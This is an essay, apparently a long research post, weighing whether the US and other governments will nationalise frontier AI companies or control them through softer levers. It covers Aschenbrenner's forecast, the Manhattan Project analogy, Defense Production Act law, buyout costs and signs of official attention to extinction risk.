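A sudden takeoff is the strongest exception today. Outsiders can watch the hardware grow, since even the fastest builders need many months to build a data centre, but they can't watch the software improve. In the autumn of 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models independently, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who forecast AI progress for a living, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Tomasik's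 exception, in which nobody realises what is coming, no longer fits, because the companies announce what they are trying to build. A milder version does fit, in which officials know roughly what is coming but get the date wrong by a year or two.

### Whether a government could build it

Readers of the 2013 post soon argued about whether a government could build AGI. One remarked that governments were having trouble with simple websites. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, had broken down at its launch two months earlier. Others answered that the Pentagon's research agency had started the internet and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been ahead of everyone in cryptography. They also argued that governments could hire the smartest people because they were the richest employers.

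The sceptics replied that above a certain salary, good engineers care more about their work and colleagues than about money. Many would rather earn $150,000 at Google doing something they thought good than $200,000 from a government doing something they thought bad. One reader doubted that officials who had never had to survive in a market could recognise talent. Another said that the most capable scientists they knew all worked for government organisations, and a third pointed out that public money pays for most basic research, though neither point is much evidence about who writes the best software.

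The sceptics have been right about hiring so far, since no civil service pays what Meta offered its rivals' researchers. But one participant argued that governments could still take over AI development. A government that saw AGI as a security threat could forbid companies to build it, just as it stops them from selling advanced weapons privately. With no companies to compete against, it would need to be only moderately competent.

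That answer would be better if there were only one country. If the United States closed its best AI companies and then built slowly, it would lose its lead to China, as the West Point cadets feared. Foreign competition therefore gives a government a reason to take over the companies with their staff in place and keep them content enough to go on working.

### Aschenbrenner's dates

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described how and when he expected the US government to take over AI projects in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

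In his account, AI models take a startling step forward every year, until somebody shows that a model can do something frightening, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems by itself. Scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that superintelligence is close. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading labs may be the final push. Officials in Washington then decide that the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, the labs "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

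Aschenbrenner supported this with two cases in which the American government acted very slowly and then very fast. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb took longer. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. In 1941 the committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort began only that December.

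Aschenbrenner expected the government to be indifferent at first and to take over AI projects later. Years of official indifference are therefore only weak evidence against a takeover. His forecast is still testable because he gave years for it.

| Step | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Achieved, at least in mathematics |
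| Washington becomes frightened | 2026–27 | Intelligence agencies are concerned, but the president dismisses the risk of extinction |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | The leading labs have not merged into one |
| AI research accelerates explosively | 2028–29 | Lifland and colleagues expect this to begin in 2027 |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet reached |

AI has advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted or faster, but the politics has moved more slowly. His forecast of a government project runs to the end of 2028, so it could still prove right. Even so, he wanted the government to act a couple of years before an intelligence explosion, so that it had time to secure the labs and prepare its officials. He warned that if it acted only once the explosion was under way, the labs' secrets would already have been stolen. If AI research takes off in 2027 and the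 government keeps to his political timetable, it will start to act during the explosion.

Aschenbrenner forecast an extensive form of soft nationalisation, which would not require any shares to change hands. He wrote that the project need not look like "literal nationalization" and expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies. Private companies help to make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and he admitted that, by that standard, his project would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands.

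### Two men at the door

Seth Herd thinks a takeover could be much simpler. In the post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, he wrote that a couple of armed officials need only visit the company and say that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. He thinks existing security law would probably be enough, because AGI clearly affects national security. If it wasn't, he expects that Congress would pass whatever was missing faster than any bipartisan bill in history. Developers who moved to another country would, he thinks, get the same visit from that country's armed officials.

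Herd said he was not a lawyer and that his legal opinion came from a chatbot, so the claim about existing law deserves only modest weight. The argument depends little on that claim, because even though a company might well win in court after a year, few executives would want to spend that year fighting a government that believed the country's survival was at stake.

One reader thought the balance of power had already shifted towards technology companies, because politicians have to win elections and the companies can push bad news about them to the top of a search page. The reader added that the companies carry the messages officials would use to plan a takeover. Herd granted that Google and Meta might have this kind of influence but said that OpenAI and Anthropic did not, since they controlled no media. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because many people have since begun to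 ask chatbots about the news.

Herd expected elected politicians to miss the importance of AGI until it was too late, but thought it impossible that everyone in national security would. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) suggests that national security officials could miss it too, because the law restricts what they can learn about the labs. Harris and Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security of frontier AI, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They point out that American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, and a former researcher told them that officials were not even allowed to talk to people at the labs. Chinese spies have no such limits, and the brothers suspect that, at any given time, Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does.

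Some people who could have told those officials chose not to. Tomasik asked around privately before posting his essay, because a friend had worried that governments might take the idea seriously and start racing sooner. Herd also kept quiet until Aschenbrenner made the subject public, in case others were silent for the same reason.

Harris and Harris want the government to prepare for a national superintelligence project, and they expect officials to recognise the need for one suddenly. Most of their evidence concerns security. Former special forces soldiers toured a data centre worth about $2 billion and concluded that an attacker could disable it for $20,000 to $30,000. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The brothers believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. During a tour, one lab researcher took Jeremie Harris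 aside and urged him to recommend nationalisation.

The report proposes a partnership rather than a project run by the government. Companies would build the models, and the government would supervise, including over security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Most of the specialists the brothers asked, including officials, thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day. The brothers judged that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which knows about supercomputers and about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

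Cost was another reason Harris and Harris favoured a partnership. Analysts expected the biggest cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That was nearly a fifth of everything Congress allots each year through its ordinary spending bills. Altman's old prediction that governments would have more resources than any company now looks doubtful in peacetime. Congress might pay in an emergency, but Harris and Harris expect that it would first need to see AI do something resembling a weapon of mass destruction, by which time it would be too late to build the project securely. Although they are convinced that superintelligence will be a weapon, and spent a year working out how the state should take charge of it, they would let private investors keep funding the work and earn a return on whatever the project can safely sell.

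### What the Manhattan Project shows

The atomic bomb is the main historical support for the claim that states do not leave decisive weapons in private hands. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds comparisons to the bomb project throughout official talk about AI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But conditions in the 1940s made state ownership far easier than it would be in 2026.

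When scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, nobody was selling anything based on it. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that without military funding, a few research reactors would have appeared over a period of years before anyone asked whether they could produce electricity at a reasonable price. When Congress reserved nuclear plants for the government in 1946, it hardly had to expropriate anyone, because the government had paid for nearly everything and was the only customer. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have private investors, and customers all over the world.

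The Manhattan Project was also secret, which made things simpler for the officials in charge. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how Roosevelt's advisers deliberately kept Congress uninformed and paid for the early research from the president's discretionary funds. The cost rose to $2 billion, five times the first estimate, without public debate. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Nobody could take over OpenAI in secret, because its investors, its customers and the Chinese government would quickly notice.

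The secrecy didn't work very well either, since Soviet spies got deep into the project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas leak and leave rivals close behind. A state might therefore nationalise its labs to secure a long lead and still not get one. Hatz argues that a precedent can be useful by showing what will not work, and defends the analogy on those grounds against critics who object that AI is general-purpose and that private companies lead its development. But one case in such unusual conditions is weak evidence that states always take such technology for themselves.

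The Second World War also provides a counterexample, which Aschenbrenner himself mentions. The American government owned the atomic bomb project, but it bought the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop, from Boeing, a private company. These were the two most expensive American weapons programmes of the war. Boeing later made the B-47 and B-52 for the Air Force and used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner.

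*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues from cases like Boeing's that a government can protect its military secrets by controlling the last steps of production rather than the whole industry. This is why electricity and computing stayed mostly private even though they transformed warfare. In the 1960s, for example, the Air Force could buy ordinary integrated circuits and keep only the missile guidance systems secret.

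Whether AI fits that pattern depends on whether it has a separate last step that makes it dangerous. A circuit is harmless until somebody builds it into a missile. One participant in the 2013 discussion argued that AGI has no such harmless form, since a civilian AGI would threaten the world's security merely by existing. If the model that helps an accountant can also break into a power grid, the commercial product is also the dangerous one. That is the best reason to expect governments to treat AI as they treated the bomb. However, companies can release weaker or more restricted models to the public and give the full version only to government-approved customers. AI then has something like a last step, which a government can guard without owning the company, but only until restricted models become easy to copy or unlock.

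So far, American officials have invoked the Manhattan Project but have not copied its government ownership. In late 2025 the Trump administration announced the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies. A commentator in the South China Morning Post complained that the American state had gone from owner in the 1940s to "a mere tenant".

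### How far the companies have got

By the end of November 2026, AI models from private companies had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. They were also writing most of the code at the leading labs. In early 2025, employees had told Harris and Harris that AI wrote as much as half the code at their labs. No government had nationalised any of these companies. That November, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) was still urging the American left to demand nationalisation.

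In 2013 almost anyone would have said that an AI project that proved the Riemann hypothesis had got far. If "far" means scientific work at the level of the best humans, the claim that no project can get far without being nationalised is false, as it already was if "far" meant commercial success. If "far" means AI that automates AI research, the claim is doubtful but not yet false, because models do a large part of that work but people still direct it. None of this counts against the claim that a state will step in before superintelligence.

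A defender of the stronger version could answer that officials will act when they see AI produce a weapon, not when they see it prove a theorem. But in the argument for takeover, the danger comes from general ability, so officials who believed the argument would not wait for a military demonstration. Either they don't yet believe that AI will be decisive in war, in which case the neglect camp is right about AI's military importance as well as extinction risk, or they do believe it and are content to leave the companies in private hands. The second possibility would count against the argument's most important premise, that governments will take control of a technology they expect to be decisive in war.

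The surviving version of the argument leaves a government very little time. Lifland and colleagues count a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, even the one with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

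These dates could easily be wrong. The forecasters' biggest reason for changing their minds was METR's estimate of the speed-up at one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecasters' simpler methods also give different dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives the second half of 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028, which is still only about a year and a half away.

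The US government took more than two years to get from Einstein's letter to a full-scale bomb project. A superintelligence project that started in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would reach that stage in early 2029. New secure data centres would take many months to build, and Harris and Harris expect that replacing the Chinese parts inside them would take years. If these forecasts are even roughly right, a government that wants control before superintelligence arrives will have to take control of existing companies, buildings and staff. It can do that quickly. Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 took effect within hours because he left the companies' presidents running them.

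## The case that governments will control AI companies without owning them

Some people expect governments to control AI companies without owning them, as President Truman did with steel mills in 1952. He seized the mills to keep them making steel during the Korean War, for which he needed only temporary control. With AI, officials care most about a few decisions, such as who may use a dangerous model and how to keep it from China, and they can get the final say on those without buying the companies.

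Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, set out this view in 2024 under the name soft nationalisation. They agreed with much of the case for a takeover and expected officials to take increasing control. But they thought a Manhattan Project for AI, like the one Aschenbrenner had just predicted, was only one way this could happen, and an unlikely one.

### What ownership would add

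Cheng and Katzke mainly argue that a government wants only some kinds of control over AI. It wants a say over AI for hacking and weapons, and it wants to keep the technology from its rivals, but it has much less interest in how an accountant uses a chatbot. A state could therefore control everything that touches national security without owning shares in AI companies. Buying the companies would add little control that it wanted and would cause a great deal of legal and political trouble.

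They gave several reasons why full nationalisation would be a last resort. American officials generally believe that competition between private companies produced the country's lead in AI. The industry had also grown too big to take over easily. By 2024 it had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people, and Nvidia, which made about 80% of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion by itself. Google and Microsoft had built their long-term plans around AI models, so taking only their AI labs would damage the rest of each company.

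One reader replied that these reasons would matter to a government that saw AI as a normal technology. If officials came to believe that superintelligence would shape the future of civilisation, the reader expected them to overcome the obstacles and adopt full nationalisation, or something that looked the same in practice. Cheng and Katzke answered that officials would need years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try many milder measures in the meantime. They expected government involvement to grow over two to five years, and thought that full nationalisation would depend on how well those measures worked. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, officials may have less time than that.

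Economic theory offers a better reason to want ownership. A contract covers only the situations its drafters foresaw, and the owner decides everything else. In 1997 the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used this idea to work out when a government should run a service itself. They favoured public ownership where a contractor could save money by cutting quality in ways that no contract can rule out, and private ownership where innovation matters a lot. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because nobody can yet specify in a contract what makes a superintelligence safe, and a company that stops innovating soon falls behind.

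### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of measures, which they call levers. Most run from mild to severe.

| Area | A mild measure | A severe measure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitor key figures and incidents | Station officials inside the company |
| Management | Appoint government advisers | Choose the executives |
| Joint projects | Sign one-off contracts | Merge key teams into a federal agency |
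| Development | Require reports on training | Ban training above a set size |
| Customers | Ask for a list of major customers | Make a state agency the only distributor |
| Uses | Require reports of misuse | Let a state agency decide every use |
| Computing power | Register chips and clusters | Take over the main data centres |
| Staff | Require security clearances | Conscript researchers |
| Research | Classify some findings | Take the intellectual property |
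| Cybersecurity | Require reports of break-ins | Send government teams to test the defences |
| Containment | Require isolated testing | Give a federal agency an off switch |
| Shares | Buy a minority stake | Buy the whole company |
| Profits | Limit profit-shifting abroad | Cap investors' returns |

Several of the severe measures have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, and replaced their chief executives.

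Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine enough measures from several rows to meet their security needs, and to add stronger ones as events make them necessary, with no set timetable or order. They give three invented scenarios. In 2027 China and Saudi Arabia lure away top American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions, and the United States responds by restricting where key researchers may work and placing liaison officers in the labs. In 2029 American spies learn that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and the government demands security clearances and seats on company boards, and requires permits for the best chips. The government buys a whole company only in the last scenario, set in 2035. The company is a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government compensates the shareholders, takes over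 the staff and forbids everyone else to do similar work.

The Cairo Review predicts a more definite order in which government control will grow. The government first obtains information through reports, tests and disclosure of incidents. It then gains a say over risky training runs and releases. After that, it draws the companies into classified work and secures priority access to their chips and electricity. Ownership becomes a serious option only if officials find all these measures inadequate, or after a crisis.

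### Electricity, steel and AI

The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* makes a similar forecast for a different reason, which is that electricity and computing stayed mostly private although armies depend on them. Steel and explosives did too. The armed forces bought what they needed, and often they weren't the largest customer.

These examples are mostly American. Britain nationalised its electricity supply in 1948 and most of its steel industry in 1951, mainly for economic and political reasons. The comparison shows that military importance does not force a state to nationalise an industry, but a state might still do so for other reasons.

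On this view the government needs to guard only what is used in the last steps of production, such as the blueprints for a B-2 bomber. The post suggests that the equivalent for AI is the software and information around a model. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs. Devin, a program that helps a model work through a task in steps, raised the score to between 14% and 23%, and its makers did not need a model of their own. An army could likewise buy the same model as everyone else and connect it to secret plans and intelligence, which it already knows how to protect.

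The evidence from Devin is weaker now, because AI companies train their models to carry out long tasks and rely less on such additions. The comparison with electricity works for most uses of AI, where the state has little reason to interfere. But the most capable models can be dangerous without any additions, so officials will want more say over their security and release than a customer normally gets. That doesn't require ownership.

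### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act lets officials require a company to accept a contract and to put government orders first. They can also allocate materials, services and facilities, as they did when they rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since then. The Act also lets the government collect information from companies and offer them grants, loans and promises to buy. President Trump authorised these incentives for energy projects in April 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

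It is doubtful whether the Act lets officials demand a product that doesn't exist yet. If the Pentagon wants to use a model without the limits in the company's contract, it can argue that it is buying the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours that argument. The company can reply that the limits are part of what it sells. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests looks much more like a demand for a new product, and Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow such orders. The company could also claim that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled. But disobeying an order is a crime, so the company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days.

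None of these powers transfers a company's shares to the government. The original Act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The power to compel production will lapse too unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date, and that power is not among the few sections it lists as surviving. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of a stopgap budget. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Congress passed the budget, which runs until 11 December. The Act's extension probably ends on the same day. A bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit presidents to one year of using the Act to control civilian distribution of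 any material, with one possible extension of 180 days.

A president needs the support of Congress to seize a company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised Truman's order to seize the steel mills. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government said its procedure was too slow. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress approves, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has refused. Later courts adopted this as the standard test.

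Youngstown therefore protects AI companies from a president acting alone, but not from a president and Congress acting together. A president might also be able to use section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote that section with factories in mind, and nobody knows whether a court would apply it to an AI model.

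Declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 would not let the president run an American business. The act applies to threats that come largely from abroad, and lets the president freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it to stop a foreign fund from investing in an AI company, or to stop a company from selling to a Chinese customer. The Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026, and Rozenshtein expects courts to be just as sceptical when officials claim other sweeping powers under unclear laws.

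If Congress authorised a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, though it could take the property first and pay later. Temporary control can cost much less. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike and left the owners' managers in charge. The Supreme Court decided in 1951 that this was a taking and awarded one mining company $2,241.26 for its losses.

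Strict rules can also count as a taking. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that compulsory licences, limits on computing power or forced sharing of models might qualify if they made private AI development unprofitable. Courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. This test comes from a 1978 case in which New York City stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building a tower on top of it. The owner lost, as have most later claimants, so a government can usually regulate a company heavily without paying compensation.

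### The price of OpenAI and Anthropic

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at market value might cost the US government about $950 billion, or seven weeks of its spending at about $7 trillion a year. This is a rough estimate based on revenue, because Anthropic's $380 billion valuation from February 2026 is out of date. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the annualised revenue of each company at $19 billion in early 2026. jhallard wrote around the same time that investors valued such companies at about 25 times their revenue, which makes each worth $475 billion.

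Revenue has grown since then, and owners would demand the price on the day of the takeover, so the table includes two higher, illustrative figures. It also shows the interest the government would owe if it borrowed the whole sum at 4.5%.

| Price of both companies | Share of a year's federal spending | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| $950 billion | 14% | $43 billion |
| $2 trillion | 29% | $90 billion |
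| $4 trillion | 57% | $180 billion |

The interest is a better measure of the burden than the price, because the government would own two valuable companies in return. Even $180 billion a year in interest is far less than the United States spends on its armed forces, so a government that believed AI would decide the next war could pay it.

Running the companies might be harder to afford than buying them. *After the AI Crash* reports that five large cloud companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, several times what they spent in 2021. That equals about 10% of federal spending. Much of the investment pays for the data centres that frontier models need. If private investors lost interest after a takeover, Congress would have to replace a good part of that money every year.

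Buying an AI company would cost much less after a crash. Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors reject them. The US government did something similar with General Motors, which went bankrupt in 2009. The Treasury took a majority of the new company's shares, sold the last of them in 2013 and lost more than $10 billion. A similar rescue could leave the government owning an AI company even if no official thought of AI as a weapon.

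### What the money would buy

A government that seized an AI company would get the data centres, the code and the trained models, but it couldn't force the staff to stay, or to work hard if they did. jhallard calls a seized model a "depreciating asset", since it would fall behind the best commercial models within about three months. Most of the knowledge of how to build the next model is unwritten. Even insiders often can't explain why one training run goes better than another, so a new team with the same files might not repeat the company's success.

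A simple calculation shows how quickly a slowdown would matter. jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026. Suppose the United States nationalised all its frontier companies and Chinese companies went on at their usual speed. If the takeover cut American progress to a fraction *s* of the Chinese rate, the lead would disappear after

7 ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

If the project moved at half the Chinese speed, its lead would last 14 months, and at 80% of the Chinese speed, 35 months. A government that expected superintelligence within a year might accept either slowdown, while one that expected it in the 2030s would be giving up the race. So the staffing problem is a better argument against an early takeover than against one shortly before superintelligence.

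Frank Whittle's firm Power Jets, which had developed Britain's first jet engine, lost senior staff after the government nationalised it in 1944 for about £135,000. Officials later decided that it should do research and leave building engines to established manufacturers. Whittle resigned in January 1946, and more than a dozen senior engineers soon did the same. British jet engines remained among the best in the world because Rolls-Royce and other private companies had already learned to make them. If the government had nationalised the whole industry, it would have had no private companies to fall back on.

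Staff may have less power to resist in future. AI companies are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can, and jhallard thinks this will shift power from researchers to executives. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people could not function under government pressure, whereas one with 15 executives and automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments have plenty of ways to pressure executives. The government might therefore do best to wait, which would make a takeover easier but also make ownership less necessary, because officials could get what they wanted by pressuring a few executives.

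### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 against every form of nationalisation, including minority stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". In a market, many companies try different ideas and customers decide which ones survive. Thierer wrote that if the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials.

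Thierer supports this with the example of the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that set American air routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the agency had come to serve the airlines it was supposed to regulate, and helped to abolish it. A more recent example is U.S. Steel, in which the Trump administration holds a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions. Thierer reports that the administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and fears that officials with a stake in AI companies would similarly pressure them over what their models may say. The U.S. Steel case shows that a government can overrule a company's managers while other people own nearly all of it.

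The economist Tyler Cowen made a related case in The Free Press in March 2026. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued that nationalisation would give America's competitors the lead, because private companies built the best models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. In the closing passage, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy". Cowen's remedy combined capitalism with careful military purchasing and some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s.

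Thierer and Cowen were writing about what governments should do, so their arguments help a forecast only if officials accept them, as some do. Thierer quotes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, warning that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. But governments at war have often accepted heavy economic losses. In February 1942 the United States stopped making civilian cars, one of its largest industries, so that the factories could produce tanks and aircraft. A president who believed that AI would decide a war would be unlikely to reject nationalisation because it would reduce competition between AI companies.

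Even so, the car companies stayed private. President Wilson had done something similar in December 1917, when he took control of nearly all the railways and paid their owners a guaranteed income until he returned them in 1920. During the Second World War the US government also built and owned hundreds of new factories, but it usually hired private companies to run them. It could do the same with data centres. Britain sometimes went further. In 1943 it took over the shares of the aircraft maker Short Brothers because officials were unhappy with its management. War makes governments willing to override markets, but in the United States it has usually led to temporary control rather than permanent ownership.

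### What would prove the forecast wrong

The forecast of soft nationalisation can easily become too broad to test. One of Cheng and Katzke's readers pointed out that some of their milder levers, such as government contracts and ordinary oversight, hardly count as soft nationalisation, and Cheng and Katzke agreed. If every contract counts, the forecast was already true when they made it, and if a full buyout also counts, as the last lever, no outcome could contradict it.

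The forecast is specific enough to test if control means the final say over training and releases. It would then be wrong if AI took over most AI research while executives still had that say, even if companies submitted reports, agreed to voluntary tests and held large Pentagon contracts. People who expect governments to act too late have always predicted that companies would keep control.

The prediction that governments will control AI companies without owning them would also be wrong if a government took a majority of the shares or assets of a leading frontier company and kept them for more than a year. This should count even if the company had gone bankrupt, although a rescue for economic reasons would not contradict Cheng and Katzke's claim that national security doesn't require ownership. Buying one small company with a dangerous product, as in their 2035 scenario, would not count.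 A sudden jump from voluntary cooperation to full ownership would refute the prediction that control will grow in steps.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push the United States towards a takeover: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Each would test Cheng and Katzke's forecast that the government will control AI companies without owning them. They will look right if officials respond by demanding access, security and a veto over releases. Their theory will have failed if officials ask Congress for the power to buy or seize the companies while those milder demands are still working, because officials will have valued ownership more than the theory predicts.

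## How much attention governments have paid to extinction risk from AI

Officials cannot react to a dangerous model unless somebody in government is watching for one, and in 2021 Ozzie Gooen could see little sign that anyone was. A reader of Gooen's post, Peter Wildeford, asked what it would look like if the US government did mind that companies were trying to build AGI. Gooen replied with six signs:

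1. Politicians talk about AGI in public.
2. Staff from the CIA or the National Security Agency go to AGI events and ask a lot of questions.
3. Security or military officials deal with both the companies and the researchers who worry about AGI.
4. Laws single out AGI or similar general-purpose AI.
5. Agencies publish reports with detailed scenarios.
6. Government bodies hire promising AGI specialists.

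Gooen wrote this list five years ago, so nobody can have picked the signs to suit the evidence of December 2026.

### Scoring the six signs

Politicians now often discuss extinction risk from AI. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). He also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", two months after dismissing the warnings about extinction.

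Intelligence officers at a conference leave little public trace, so nobody outside the agencies can tell whether this sign of government attention has appeared. One reader of the 2021 thread assumed that spy agencies were already tracking AI companies, and another thought that an agency with such a programme might well keep it quiet.

Evidence of contact between officials and worried researchers is strongest in Britain. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and employs people who study how AI might escape control. On 28 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how concerned they were about the pace of progress. In the United States, under an order of June 2026, the government invites companies to submit their models for a voluntary review before release.

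Congress mentioned AGI in the defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not use the term, but it has a chapter on general-purpose models.

In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 and said it could not rule out an existential threat from a badly controlled future system. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, of 30 November 2026, describes how AI might do most or all of the work of developing its successors, but adds that progress could also slow down. The nearest American equivalent is a report that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' company. The report warned in 2024 of an "extinction-level threat", and carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views.

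Governments have also hired specialists. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, as head of AI safety at its new institute. Jade Leung, whose thesis on the politics of strategic technologies Haydn Belfield had recommended in the 2021 thread, later became chief technology officer of the British institute and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI.

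| Sign | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians discuss AGI | Yes (Trump, November 2026) | Yes (Burnham, November 2026) |
| Intelligence staff attend AGI events | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Officials deal with companies and worried researchers | Partly (voluntary reviews, June 2026) | Yes (UK, November 2026) |
| Laws single out AGI or general-purpose AI | Yes (defence act, December 2025) | Yes (EU AI Act, 2024) |
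| Agencies publish scenarios | Partly (a contractor's report, 2024) | Yes (UK, October 2023) |
| Governments hire specialists | Yes (April 2024) | Yes (UK, since 2023) |

By this test, governments are paying attention to AGI. Gooen had allowed for that, since governments can quickly start paying attention to an issue they had ignored, particularly in the United States.

However, the test is much weaker evidence of attention to extinction risk. Gooen was mainly worried that a company might use AGI to seize power, and a government could show all six signs because it wanted AGI for its own army. A government could also produce all six with little effort, by hiring a few people, holding some meetings and adding a clause to a defence bill.

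### From Bletchley to Paris

The first wave of official concern about extinction risk from AI came in 2023, without an AI disaster to prompt it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

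In November 2023 Sunak held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology but did not mention extinction. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week. President Biden had just used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest training runs.

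Governments reversed much of this in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. At the next big summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

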